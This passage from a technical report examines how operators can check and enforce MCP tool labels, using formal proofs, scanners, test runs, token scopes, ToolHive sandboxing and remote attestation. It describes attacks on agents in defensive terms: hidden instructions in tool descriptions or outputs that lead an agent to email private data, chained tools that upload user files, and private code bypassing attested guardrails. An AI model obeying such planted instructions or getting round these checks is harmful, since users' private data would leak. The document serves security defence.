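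Some of those annotations are correct by MCP's own definition. Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, but under the standard a tool that only adds something is not destructive. When two people judged a sample of the tools, they differed from the models only on actions that the models had labelled destructive and the people considered reversible or harmless. The two models gave different answers for 11% of tools even with access to the code, so an annotation checker would need a precise definition for its results to be useful.

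An operator also needs to know what share of the reassuring labels are false. In a hypothetical market of 1,000 tools, 200 are destructive, and 20 of these carry a reassuring label. If 400 of the harmless tools also carry one, then 20 of the 420 reassuring labels, or about 5%, are false. If only 80 of the harmless tools carry one, the share is 20 of 100, or 20%. The study by Yao and colleagues doesn't give the numbers needed to calculate this share for real tools.

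Structured labels should be easier to compare with code than free text is. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes a method that reduces each skill to two sets, its declared capabilities D and its actual capabilities A, using categories such as network access, file access and credentials. A − D then contains the undeclared capabilities, and D − A contains the declared capabilities that the skill never needs. If the vendor of `format_agenda` declared no capabilities and the code opened a network connection, A − D would contain "network". Working out A is still difficult, because it requires the same search through code and libraries as before.

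### What a proof would establish

DCIChecker gives an organised judgment, whereas formal verification aims for certainty. Someone states a property of a program in logic and writes a proof that the program has it, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that settles the question for every program, but a person or an AI can still find a proof for a particular one. If they don't find a proof, the label might be false, or the proof might just be hard to find.

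Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding it, so the vendor could find the proof and ship it with the package. The client would run the proof checker before accepting the label. An invalid proof would fail the check, so the operator wouldn't need to trust the vendor's honesty or competence on that point. The computer scientist George Necula described this arrangement in 1997 as proof-carrying code.

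For "read-only", let s be the state of every system the tool can reach, let x be the input, and let after(s, x) be the state once the tool has run. The property is

after(s, x) = s, for every s and every x

A proof of this would cover all 1,024 paths in the earlier example, and every input. But a read-only tool can still leak, as a web search does when the query mentions a medical condition. Privacy needs another property. Let out(x) be everything that outsiders can observe when the tool runs on input x. Then

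out(x) = out(x′), whenever x and x′ differ only in their private parts

Computer scientists call this property noninterference. The June version of `format_agenda`, which runs on the user's own machine, has it, since outsiders see nothing whether the agenda contains a medical appointment or a haircut. The September version sends them different text in the two cases, so no valid proof of noninterference exists for it.

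The analysis by Doshi and colleagues took every tool's labels as given. A proof about each tool's code could justify those labels, within the limits of what the proof assumes. A vendor could satisfy the proof checker and still leak the appointment if any of these assumptions failed:

| Assumption | How the appointment could still leak |
|---|---|
| The logical statement captures what the operator means by the label | The statement covers network traffic, and the tool saves the agenda in a shared folder |
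| The description of libraries and outside services is accurate | The proof treats a library function as pure calculation, and the function uploads a crash report |
| The tool runs within the limits of the proof | The proof covers agendas of up to 100 events, and the tool copies longer ones |
| The user runs the code that the proof is about | The vendor releases a new version |

A fingerprint of the package would be enough for the last row. The other rows need a person who understands both the logic and the tool.

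Having experts write such proofs by hand is too expensive for a free calendar tool. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Language models can now write machine-checked proofs, which should lower the cost.

Even a successful proof may cover less than an operator would like. Suppose someone proves that single-threaded programs built from a certain library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Ordinary testing couldn't establish this, because there are too many inputs to try. But the proof wouldn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several threads.

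Proving that a tool is read-only would often be harder than proving that it has no memory errors, which depends mostly on the program itself. A tool's effects depend on databases, file systems and web services, and someone would have to describe all of these in logic. There is also a lot of code to check. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* examines 124,267 MCP server projects with available source code.

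Small tools that only transform their input are the best candidates for proof. A `format_agenda` tool that only formats an agenda needs no network connection or files, so a proof could cover nearly everything it does. For a tool that edits a calendar through another company's web service, a vendor could prove which requests the tool sends, but not what the service does with them. If the vendor runs the tool on its own server, even a complete proof applies only to the published code, which may differ from the code the server runs.

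## How far can scanners and test runs be trusted?

Few operators will get a proof for every tool, or an auditor who reads all the code. Running a security scanner, or starting the tool and watching what it does, takes less work. But most MCP scanners look for known kinds of weakness and don't check labels, so they can report "no findings" without comparing `readOnlyHint` with the tool's behaviour.

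A server can pass one of these checks and fail the other. A calendar tool that pastes the user's text straight into a database query is open to attack even if all its labels are true. `format_agenda` could be well written and secure against outsiders, and still send every appointment to its vendor.

### What scanners examine

Scanners draw on four kinds of evidence, and many combine several of them:

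| Evidence | Typical finding | A false label it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool metadata | A description containing hidden instructions for the model | "Read-only" beside a plain, polite, untrue description |
| Source code | A system command built from the user's text | "Read-only" on a tool whose upload looks like an ordinary web request |
| Libraries | An old version with a published vulnerability | "Read-only" on a tool with an up-to-date library that uploads crash reports by design |
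| Live responses | A server that answers without a login | "Read-only" on a tool that copies data out of the tester's sight |

Cisco AI Defense offers a scanner that can apply text-matching rules, query a language model for a judgement, and check Python libraries against lists of known vulnerabilities.

A scanner's reliability can vary widely by type of weakness. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers for eight classes of weakness and checked 294 of the findings by hand, and 56% were real overall. For libraries without a fixed version, 39 of 42 findings were real, because the fault is visible in a single line. For command injection, where an attacker's text ends up in a system command, only 7 of 42 were real, because the fault depends on where the text goes next. Correcting for these false alarms cut the estimated share of servers with command injection from 1.06% to 0.18%.

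The scanner rarely missed the kinds of weakness it covered. Kraishan inspected 120 files in which the scanner had reported nothing and found a real problem in two. But false labels are not among the eight classes of weakness the scanner checks for.

### A warning about nearly every server

To study scanners on a large scale, researchers need servers they can run, and most public listings lead only to source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MCPZoo*, described an automated way to get them running:

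1. A software agent reads a server's code and works out which settings and libraries it needs.
2. The agent writes instructions for building the server in a Docker container, a self-contained environment for running software.
3. If the build fails, the agent reads the error messages, changes the instructions and tries again, up to a limit.
4. The researchers check that the container runs and that the server answers basic MCP requests, such as a request for its tool list.

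Of 56,053 distinct servers, 16,356 were running. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) used a team of agents to build and repair servers, and expanded the collection to 64,611 unique servers. More than 37,288 of these support dynamic analysis, meaning researchers can study them while they run.

Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky. Chen and colleagues checked a sample of the alerts by hand and found that fewer than half were correct. Different scanners also gave clearly inconsistent results.

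A buyer can infer very little from a warning that applies to almost everything. Let B mean that a server is dangerous and F that the scanners call it risky. By Bayes' rule,

P(B | F) = P(F | B) × P(B) / P(F) ≤ P(B) / 0.9689 ≈ 1.03 × P(B)

because P(F | B) can't be more than 1. If 10% of all servers are dangerous, then at most 10.3% of the "risky" ones are. The limit applies to that overall verdict, and a single scanner that flags fewer servers could be more informative.

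The alerts are still worth checking even though most are false. If every server got five alerts, each with a 40% chance of being true independently of the others, about 92% of servers would have at least one real weakness (1 − 0.6⁵). A buyer learns more from the individual alerts than from the overall score, particularly if the alerts point to a line of code that someone can check.

Clean results are rare, so one could be more informative, but it may also mean that the scanner didn't understand the code. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which a code scanner found nothing wrong with seven deliberately vulnerable JavaScript servers. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) reports that one scanner of the time caught only four of 120 purpose-built malicious servers.

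### Getting a second opinion

More detailed figures on disagreement come from ClawHub, a market for agent skills rather than MCP servers. *After the Party* (2026) compares three scanners there: a language model, a static code checker and the malware-checking service VirusTotal. Of the 61,990 listings that all three covered, an operator who blocked anything with at least one flag would block 24,148 (39%), while one who required all three to agree would block only 446 (0.7%). *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) also found that no two scanners agreed much more often than chance would predict (Cohen's κ of at most 0.082).

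A service that recognises malware and a language model that reads instructions look for different problems, so the three scanners can disagree about a listing without two of them being wrong. A clean result from one scanner therefore can't replace a check by another.

Having a model recheck its own findings may add little. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used an agent based on Google's Gemini to search more than 19,000 MCP code repositories, and it reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. When they had the same model remove doubtful cases, just over 15,000 remained. They then gave a random sample of 2,287 of these to an agent running a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438. People confirmed 93 of the 438 as exploitable.

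In more than half of the 438 cases, the second agent had ignored the context. It warned, for instance, that an attacker could misuse a query to change a database, although the tool already let its users do that. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes. Oliveira and Fiser also didn't check the 1,849 reports that the second agent rejected, so some of those may have been real.

Their headline estimate of about 770 vulnerable repositories is less sound. They multiplied 19,000 repositories by 4.1%, the share of sampled reports that proved true. Multiplying the roughly 15,000 reports by that share would be more consistent, and gives about 610 vulnerabilities. The number of affected repositories could be lower, since one repository can contain several vulnerabilities.

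### SCAN-MCP's better record

Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, got much more reliable results by limiting what the model could assert without evidence. Their system, SCAN-MCP, works in four steps:

1. It finds the code behind each tool, along with the project's own functions that the code calls.
2. A language model lists the places where outside input enters and the risky operations the code performs, and has to cite the code for each.
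3. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, the model judges whether the first could supply something the second uses. Fixed rules then link up to four tools into possible chains.
4. The model proposes a way to exploit each weakness, with an effect that a person can look for, such as a new file.

SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. Zha and colleagues then took a sample of 100 servers and tried to reproduce all 150 of its reports on them in an isolated virtual machine. They confirmed 124. They put the results of four other methods on the same servers through the same test:

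| Method | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |
| A language model given the whole repository | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, Tencent's scanner | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| Cisco's scanner, checking code against descriptions | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The 83% may be slightly too low, because the researchers counted a report as unconfirmed if they lacked a login or outside service needed to test it.

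However, this figure measures false alarms, not how many weaknesses SCAN-MCP misses. A version without its evidence filters produced 519 reports and 168 confirmed weaknesses, including all 124 from the full version. The filters therefore removed at least 44 real weaknesses along with hundreds of unconfirmed reports. SCAN-MCP also missed 43 real weaknesses in single tools that AI-Infra-Guard found. It couldn't match 9,654 of the 90,200 tools to their code, so the lack of a report on one of those tools is not evidence that the tool is safe.

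The last row of the table is the most relevant to labels, because Cisco's scanner checked whether each of the 754 tools in the sample did what its description claimed. If mismatches were as common there as the corrected estimate from DCIChecker's audit suggests, about 100 of the tools would have had one, though the samples and definitions differ. The scanner reported only two mismatches, both false alarms, so the lack of a warning about the other tools is weak evidence that their descriptions were true.

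### Tools that are harmless alone

About 31% of SCAN-MCP's reports, 8,422 in all, involve a chain of tools. Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 of the 20 chain reports in their sample, on nine of the 100 servers. They then repeated each of the 19 attacks using only the last tool in the chain, and none worked.

One chain used three ordinary tools on a server that controls a web browser. The first opens a page, the second clicks a button, and the third uploads a file. Together, they can let an agent open an attacker's page, click its upload button, and supply a private file from the user's computer. When the researchers reported this to the vendor of a widely used server, the vendor first considered it outside the project's scope, but about two weeks later fixed the way the upload tool handled file locations.

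Accurate labels don't necessarily prevent this, as a variation on the calendar agent shows. Suppose two tools are correctly labelled. `save_agenda` has clearance 1 because it writes a schedule to a folder on the user's machine and sends nothing out. `sync_folder` has clearance 0 because it copies a named folder to a public website.

1. The agent passes the private schedule (1) to `save_agenda`. Since 1 ≤ 1, the call goes ahead.
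2. The agent asks `sync_folder` to copy the folder "reports". The folder's name is public (0), and 0 ≤ 0, so this call goes ahead too.
3. The medical appointment appears on the website.

The appointment passed through the unlabelled folder, not through the second call. Rules that follow labels only through the agent's calls will miss this, unless the software also labels stored files or treats everything in the folder as private.

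Testing every combination of tools soon becomes impractical as their number grows. A set of n tools has n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so ten tools have 90 and forty have 1,560, not counting longer chains.

SCAN-MCP assumes that the server isn't malicious and that the attacker is someone who uses the server's tools, so it isn't designed to find a vendor that copies appointments on purpose. It also doesn't look inside third-party libraries, where the crash-reporting code would be. It checks only chains within one server, although agents often use several servers together.

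Tools from separate servers can also affect one another without sharing any files. Li and Gao (2025), in *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, studied four popular clients and found that if two servers offered tools with the same name, a client might call the wrong one. An operator could check one tool's label while the client ran the other. A description on one server could also change how the model used tools on another.

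### What a test run adds

Running a tool can reveal effects that a code scanner missed, including effects of the libraries it uses. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* reports that running nine servers in a sandbox exposed problems in all of them, including the seven JavaScript servers on which the code scanner had found nothing.

An operator could test the packaged version of `format_agenda` by running it in a container, giving it an agenda of invented appointments, and recording every file it changes and every connection it attempts. If the label claims that the tool contacts nobody, a single connection disproves it, even if the operator doesn't know what the tool tried to send.

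A test run has to record the right things. The system in *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) logs the host and port of blocked connections if a network monitor is running. Without one, it detects network activity only when signs of it appear in the tool's output or other captured records. A buyer who reads "no network activity observed" should therefore ask how the tester checked for it.

Evidence from the operating system is valuable because a tool's replies can look perfect while it steals data. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 agent sessions, some using real MCP servers whose code they had altered to behave maliciously. For each session, they kept one record of the tool list and conversation and another of the system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file or a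 connection. Detection programs generally did better with both records than with either alone.

On the most useful system-call measures, the typical harmless session resembled the typical malicious one, because harmless tools also open files and connections. A precise label helps because a connection that means little by itself is clear evidence of a fault if the vendor promised that the tool would make none.

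If a tool's description is vague, even a complete recording of what the tool did may not show whether it misbehaved. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes tests that replay a tool's file access using fake credentials and compare it with a policy inferred for that tool. The policy is necessary because a description can say that a tool handles local files without naming the folders it may read. If such a tool opens a password file, its description allows that, and someone still has to decide whether the tool should have opened the file.

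### How many test calls are enough?

A test covers only the inputs that the tester tries. Suppose that a tool misbehaves on a fraction r of the inputs that agents send it. If a tester picks n of those inputs at random, the chance of missing the fault every time is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If the fault affects 1% of inputs, 40 test calls have about a 67% chance of missing it, and 300 calls have about a 5% chance. After 300 clean calls, the tool could plausibly still leak one agenda in a hundred.

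The formula also holds only if the test inputs resemble real ones, and they often don't. A crash-reporting library that uploads the agenda only when the tool crashes would upload nothing during tests on hundreds of tidy agendas, but it might upload a real user's appointments when a date in an unexpected format crashes the tool. Testers who have read the code can try to cause a crash deliberately, but without the code they have to guess which conditions matter. A dishonest vendor may also be able to tell a test from real use.

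Some tests are too risky to run on live systems. To find out whether a "read-only" calendar tool deletes events, a tester needs to run it on a disposable calendar and compare the calendar's contents before and after each call.

### Testing a remote server from outside

Padilla tested how much an outsider can learn without source code. Over four scans in July 2026, the study confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet and ran 34 test modules on 414 of them. Thirteen modules examine only what the server declares, and the other 21 send it requests and study its responses.

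The tests found 68 vulnerabilities that Padilla judged worth reporting. In one case, a tool that fetched web pages took 11.9 seconds to respond when given the address of an internal cloud service, compared with 0.3 seconds in a baseline test. The delay indicated that the server was trying to reach a service that outsiders shouldn't be able to use. In another case, a search tool returned far more text than usual for a specially written query, which showed that the query could alter the tool's database command.

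Outside tests can also show whether a server requires a login and whether its tool list changes between two requests. Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a common login standard. That figure is hard to apply to MCP servers in general because the study tested only servers that were open to anyone, which left out many of those with working login systems.

Some of the results still depend on what vendors write about their tools. Padilla counted 687 tools that offered to run system commands without a login, but identified them from their names, descriptions and input formats. The count would miss a tool that could run commands if none of these showed it.

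An outside tester can detect a server contacting another machine if the tester owns that machine. Padilla's tests did this by asking tools to fetch an address the researcher controlled. The method works for a tool that fetches whatever address it is given, but not for the remote version of `format_agenda`, because the vendor can copy the appointments on its own server.

The results can also go out of date quickly. Kraishan found that among registry servers whose description, packages or addresses had changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. A remote service can also start behaving differently without any of these changing, so an operator who relies on outside tests has to repeat them regularly.

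## Which declarations can be enforced instead of checked?

A test result can go out of date as soon as the vendor changes the code, but a limit on what the code can do keeps working. If the operator runs `format_agenda` with no network connection, the tool can't upload appointments, whether its label is true, false or missing. According to the Model Context Protocol post by Hungerford and colleagues, developers of autonomous agents already tend to rely on such sandboxes because they find confirmation prompts a nuisance.

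### A token that can only read

The calendar agent's `list_events` tool needs access to a calendar that another company hosts. Instead of a password, the user can give the tool a token, a digital key that carries a list of permissions called scopes. If the calendar service offers a scope for reading only, it works like this:

1. The user logs in to the calendar service, which asks whether the tool may read events.
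2. The user agrees, and the service issues a token with that scope.
3. The tool sends the token with each request, and the service returns the events.
4. If the tool's code tries to delete an event, the service sees that the token doesn't allow it and refuses.

The tool can't use this token to change the calendar, whatever its code contains. Some large services offer such permissions. Google Drive, for example, has one scope for full access and another that only lets an app read and download files, as Unified.to's *Glossary* explains.

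A read-only calendar token enforces only part of what MCP's `readOnlyHint` declares, because the hint covers every system the tool can reach. A tool with this token could still delete files on the user's computer or change something in a second account. The token doesn't protect privacy either. The tool has permission to read a medical appointment, and the calendar service can't see what the tool does with it afterwards. A remote vendor that holds the token can also read events the agent never asked for, until the token expires or the user revokes it.

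### Requesting too much

A token limits access only as far as the scopes requested for it do. Anthropic says that Claude requests the scopes a connector advertises as required. If the connector advertises none, Claude requests the scopes published by the connector's authorization server (the system that issues its tokens), which may be broader than the connector needs. In *Advertised Connected Apps scopes are not valid*, a thread on the forum of the login company Stytch, a developer reported that Claude had requested all six scopes their service published, including `full_access`, and couldn't find a way to make it request fewer.

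An honest vendor can prevent overly broad permission requests by naming the scopes its server needs, which the Model Context Protocol recommends but doesn't require. Anthropic also lets an organisation's administrators choose which permissions Claude may request when members connect through the organisation's own login system.

Enforcement also depends on who checks the token. In the calendar example, the calendar service checks it, so the tool's vendor can't ignore the limit. But many connectors give access to the vendor's own service, and then the vendor's software decides whether to honour a read-only scope. A narrow scope still helps there if the agent makes a mistake or someone steals the token, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest vendor.

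### When permissions don't match the label

One objection to this approach is that many services don't offer a permission as narrow as the label. Under GitHub's older permission system, an app can't get read-only access to source code and has to request the `repo` scope, which includes writing, according to GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps*. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* adds that `repo` also lets an app manage an organisation's projects and team memberships. In *Github OAuth scopes*, Avisi Apps complains that its Git for Confluence app only needs to read files but has to request all of this access. Even in GitHub's own MCP server, the tool that searches commits requires `repo`, according to GitHub's documentation. A tool can therefore have an accurate read-only label and still hold a token that would let it overwrite the code.

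GitHub's newer alternatives, GitHub Apps and fine-grained personal access tokens, have more precise permissions. Where a service has nothing similar, the operator can often create a separate account with fewer rights. On GitHub, for example, scopes never give an app more access than the user has, so a token from an account that can only read the company's repositories can't change them, even with the `repo` scope. The account could still create its own repositories, so it isn't read-only in MCP's sense, and the operator has to manage one more account.

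### GitHub's read-only mode

An operator can also start GitHub's MCP server in read-only mode, which removes the tools that write. GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide* describes this mode as a strict filter that overrides every other setting, so users can't get a write tool back by requesting it by name. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026), an article from a Japanese IT company, tested this by calling `create_repository`, which was no longer in the tool list. The server replied that the tool didn't exist.

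Classmethod also read the server's code and found that the mode relies on `readOnlyHint`. The server keeps tools whose hint is true and removes those whose hint is false or whose annotations are missing. If GitHub labelled a write tool as read-only by mistake, the agent could therefore still call it.

Read-only mode stops the agent from changing a repository by mistake or because of a planted instruction. The operator still has to trust the vendor, who writes both the filter and the labels. That is reasonable with GitHub, since a company that stores its code there already trusts GitHub with it, but an unknown vendor could offer a `--read-only` option that does nothing.

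Classmethod suggests combining read-only mode with a fine-grained token. The server then shows all the tools that its other settings allow, and GitHub's API enforces the token's permissions (GitHub, 2026). If a mislabelled tool got through the filter, the API would refuse the change. This second check matters most in clients that run read-only tools without asking for approval. GitHub's guide to the server recommends the read-only setup for "leaving comments", which is a form of writing. According to Hungerford and colleagues, about 17% of users turn the mode on.

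A client can apply a similar filter to servers that have no such mode. Anthropic lets administrators block a connector's write and delete tools in Claude. If Claude sorts tools by their annotations, as Anthropic's developer portal does, a write tool falsely labeled read-only would escape the block. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, describes a stricter method that doesn't rely on annotations. The operator lists each permitted tool by name, and for Google's Gmail server the list includes tools that search messages and create drafts. If an attacker tricks the agent into calling a tool named `delete_everything`, the client refuses before anything reaches the network, even if the server offers that tool. But Metere acknowledges that a malicious server can still misbehave within its permitted tools. For example, the search tool could also delete messages.

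### Confining a server with ToolHive

The operator has much more control over a server it runs on its own machine. ToolHive, an open-source program from Stacklok, runs each MCP server in a separate container. By default, the server can't see the computer's files, and the operator decides which folders it may read or change.

A container doesn't prevent leaks if the server can still reach the internet, as Stacklok's *Who are your MCP servers talking to?* warns. ToolHive therefore also limits network connections, using a file called a permission profile. The packaged version of `format_agenda` only needs to turn one piece of text into another, so its profile can allow no connections at all:

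```json
{
  "network": {
    "outbound": {
      "insecure_allow_all": false,
      "allow_host": [],
      "allow_port": []
    }
  }
}
```

Stacklok's *Network isolation* explains how ToolHive enforces a server's list of permitted destinations. ToolHive connects the server's container to an internal network with no direct route to the internet. The only way out is through a proxy, a separate program that forwards requests to permitted destinations and refuses the rest. ToolHive configures the server's software to use the proxy, and software that ignores this setting can't connect to anything outside.

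This profile would still let the September version of `format_agenda` produce its table, but would block its attempt to copy the events. It would also block an upload by a crash-reporting library that an honest developer had forgotten. The operator wouldn't need to find either problem in the code.

ToolHive has turned on network isolation by default since version 0.30.1. But if the operator doesn't supply a profile and ToolHive's registry has none for the server, ToolHive uses one that permits web connections to any outside address. A stranger's package could then upload appointments even with network isolation on.

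Many tools also need some access to the internet. ToolHive's profile for GitHub's server permits `github.com`, `githubusercontent.com` and their subdomains. That stops the server from sending code to an unknown website, but not to an attacker's repository on GitHub, because the profile restricts hosts rather than accounts. Similarly, giving `list_events` a read-only token doesn't stop malicious code from using its own token to copy the user's events to an attacker's account on the same calendar service.

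A confined tool can also leak data through the agent. `format_agenda` could put an instruction in its table for the model to email the agenda to a certain address. The agent has a network connection even though the tool doesn't, so the operator still needs rules about what the agent may send.

### What stops working, and who has to fix it

Confinement stops some accurately labeled tools from working. ToolHive's network limits support only ordinary web traffic, so a server that connects directly to a database has to run without those limits. A server that doesn't use the proxy settings can't reach even its permitted hosts. A developer using GitHub's read-only mode can't have the agent open an issue.

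An operator can often limit the loss by making exceptions for particular tools. It could run two copies of a server, one for reading, which runs without prompts, and one for writing, which needs approval for every call. If a tool can't work within any useful limit, the operator has to either trust its vendor or do without it.

Someone also has to write the profiles. ToolHive's registry includes default profiles for many servers, but Stacklok's *Custom permissions* advises operators to check them. Help Net Security's *ToolHive* found that the container takes little work, while connecting ToolHive to a company's login and audit systems is "a second project". An operator who mainly wants to stop a formatter from uploading appointments can postpone that project.

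When a server fails, Stacklok suggests looking up the blocked connections in the proxy's log and adding the missing hosts to the profile. But an administrator who approves every blocked host could permit the upload the profile was supposed to stop. It is safer to ask why the tool needs each host before adding it. A formatter has no obvious reason to contact its vendor, so a blocked connection to the vendor is evidence that the formatter's label may be wrong.

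### Which labels can an operator enforce?

These methods work for some labels and not for others, and the result often depends on where the tool runs.

| Claim on the label | Tool on the operator's machine | Tool on the vendor's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Yes. The operator can protect files, and an outside service can refuse writes to an account | Partly. An outside service can protect the user's account with it, but nobody can stop the vendor from storing what it receives |
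| Not destructive | Partly. The operator can supply copies of files, and an outside service can withhold permission to delete or overwrite | Partly. An outside service can do the same for the user's account |
| Doesn't reach outside parties | Yes, if the tool needs no network. The operator blocks all connections | No. The vendor is already an outside party |
| Confidentiality of the data returned | As an upper limit. The operator chooses what the tool can read | Only for data from the user's accounts, where an outside service can limit access |
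| Trustworthy output | No | No |

"Not destructive" is harder to enforce than "read-only" because services often cover adding and overwriting with the same permission. GitHub, for example, has a separate scope for deleting a repository, but its `repo` scope lets an app both add and replace files.

The upper limit on confidentiality follows from the rule that anything derived from several inputs takes the strictest of their labels. If a tool with no network connection can read only the items x₁ to xₙ, including whatever the agent passes to it, then

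L(output) ≤ max(L(x₁), …, L(xₙ))

A tool that can open only a folder of public documents can't return a private one, so the operator can mark its output public without asking the vendor. Someone still has to know that everything in the folder is public.

A sandbox can control what a tool reads, changes and contacts, but it cannot ensure that the tool's output is true. `list_events` could have a read-only token and a connection to nothing but the calendar service, and still report that tomorrow is free when the calendar contains three meetings. To catch the error, someone would have to check the calendar another way. A formatter's output is easy to check, because software can compare the table with the original events. For a tool that summarises news from many websites, there may be nothing reliable to compare the summary with.

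Operators can at least restrict where a tool's output comes from. GitHub's server has a lockdown mode that checks whether the author of an item in a public repository has permission to change that repository. If not, the server leaves out the author's comments or returns an error instead of the issue. This keeps strangers' planted instructions away from the agent, but what a trusted colleague writes can still be wrong. The mode also hides bug reports written by ordinary users, which an agent may need to read.

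### Why the operator can't confine a remote tool

ToolHive can confine a local server because the operator's software controls the server's access to the disk and the network. When the tool runs on the vendor's machine, the vendor controls that access. The operator can decide what to send, but once the agenda arrives, the vendor can save it or pass it on over connections the operator can't block.

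The operator's best option is often to send the vendor less data. Software on the operator's side could replace each event's title with "busy" before passing the agenda to the remote version of `format_agenda`. The vendor could still leak the appointment times, but not that one of the appointments is at a clinic. The user would get a less informative table unless the same software put the titles back afterwards.

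### Remote attestation

Some processors can give a client evidence about the code on someone else's machine. They run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the machine's operating system can't read or alter. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, explain how remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is inside. For `format_agenda`, it could work like this:

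1. The vendor's machine loads the tool into the protected area, and the platform computes a measurement, which is a hash of exactly what it loaded.
2. The client sends a random number, so that the vendor can't reuse an old answer.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement, the random number and the key for the current connection.
4. The client checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
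5. If everything matches, the client sends the agenda over that connection.

This would fill the biggest gap in a certificate for a remote tool. In June, an auditor could read the source code, build the program and put its measurement in the certificate. If the vendor began running different code in September, the measurement would change and the client would refuse to send the agenda. A formal proof about the code would also become more useful, since the client could confirm that the server was running the program the proof covers.

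The measurement is useful only if someone has examined the source code and can rebuild exactly the same program from it. As Xie and colleagues put it, "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". If the auditor had missed a line that copies events, the program would still pass every check. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says the evidence shows that a system was launched with approved software. A program that downloads further instructions after it starts could therefore change its behavior without changing its measurement. The measurement also doesn't cover outside services that the program calls.

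The client has to trust the hardware too. Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, notes that researchers extracted attestation keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems with a device that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a vendor has if the server is in its own office. An operator should have more confidence in an attestation from a machine in a large cloud company's data centre, but then has to trust the cloud company.

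### Attested checks around private code

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested attestation on a closely related problem, that of developers falsely advertising safety checks on their agents. They put an open-source check and a developer's private agent in a protected area on Amazon's cloud, so users could verify that the check had run without seeing how the agent worked. When the researchers altered the check's code, verification failed in all ten trials.

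Protection made the checks and responses 25% to 38% slower. The protected machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary machine that could run the agent, or about $140 a month instead of $8. The cost increase would be smaller for a tool that already needed a large machine.

A tool vendor could use a similar design to run closed code inside an open-source sandbox that blocks outgoing connections. The client would verify the sandbox, and the operator wouldn't need to see the code inside it. This would come close to confining a tool on the vendor's own machine. But Jin and colleagues warn that the private part might bypass the public part, for instance by running commands inside the protected area. They also say that nobody should advertise their system as proof of safety, because a developer can find inputs that get past a genuine check.

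No tool market appears to require attestation in 2026, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's published listing requirements don't include it. A prototype, co-browser's *attestable-mcp-server*, has existed since March 2025. It gives the client evidence of the code the server is running when they connect, and anyone can rebuild the program to check the result. But when the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms last synced its entry in April 2025, the project had five stars on GitHub and no changes after its second day.

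A more active project, cMCP, was in developer preview in July 2026. It attests a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway checks each call against the operator's policy and keeps a signed record. An outsider can then verify that the gateway applied the right policy when it allowed a call to `format_agenda`. The record doesn't cover what the vendor's server did with the appointment. Siddique lists attestation of the tool server as future work.
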